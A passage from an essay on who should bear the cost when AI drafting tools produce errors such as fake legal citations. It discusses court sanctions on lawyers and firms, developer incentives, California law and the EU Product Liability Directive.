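Making the reviewer pay for everything is simple, but many reviewers can't pay. The suspended Ohio lawyer owed more than $647,000 in judgments, mostly for malpractice in a roofing dispute, and hadn't paid any of the penalties by her disciplinary hearing. Holding the professional responsible does little for a former client who can't collect the money.

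Some courts have made employers pay part of the penalty. In a case involving the Chicago Housing Authority, a judge ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. A federal judge in Maine instead ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and set up "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The High Court in *Ayinde* warned that in future cases it would ask whether the heads of firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent misuse.

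But an employer can escape responsibility too easily. The lawyer who only removed his quotation marks chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports that the court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself. That's fair if the firm also gave its lawyers time to check their work. If courts look only at policies and training records, firms will produce those without necessarily giving lawyers that time.

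These sanctions don't reach developers, because a court's power to discipline people covers those who appear before it. Suppose a research tool produces 10,000 briefs a year, of which 100 contain a fake citation, and lawyers catch 80 of those. The other 20 cost $10,000 each, or $200,000 in total. For $50,000 a year, the developer could add an automatic check that removes nine fake citations in ten. If lawyers remained equally careful, only two faulty briefs would get through and the total cost would fall by $180,000. (All these figures are invented.)

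If lawyers bear the whole loss, the developer gains from the check only if customers notice the improvement and pay for it. If the developer bears 30% of the loss, the check saves it $54,000, which covers the check's cost. The lawyers still lose $7,000 for each fake citation that gets through, so they still have good reason to review the output.

Recent American law moves only partly in this direction. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. But a developer can still argue that a person was at fault, including the doctor who approved the draft. AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have limited that argument. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to sue the maker of screening software directly, on the theory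 that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. These rulings were preliminary. The theory also depends on employers having delegated part of their decision to the software, so it fits a ranking tool better than one that only drafts letters.

The EU will soon go further for physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm.

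Suppose the woman with the dizzy spells lived in the EU and had a stroke after her doctor approved a faulty draft telling her to halve her dose. If a court found the software defective, she could claim full compensation from the developer, even though her doctor missed the error. The developer could then try to recover a share from the clinic. Courts will have to decide when one bad piece of advice makes a drafting tool defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client who lost a contract dispute because of a fake citation would still have to sue the lawyer.
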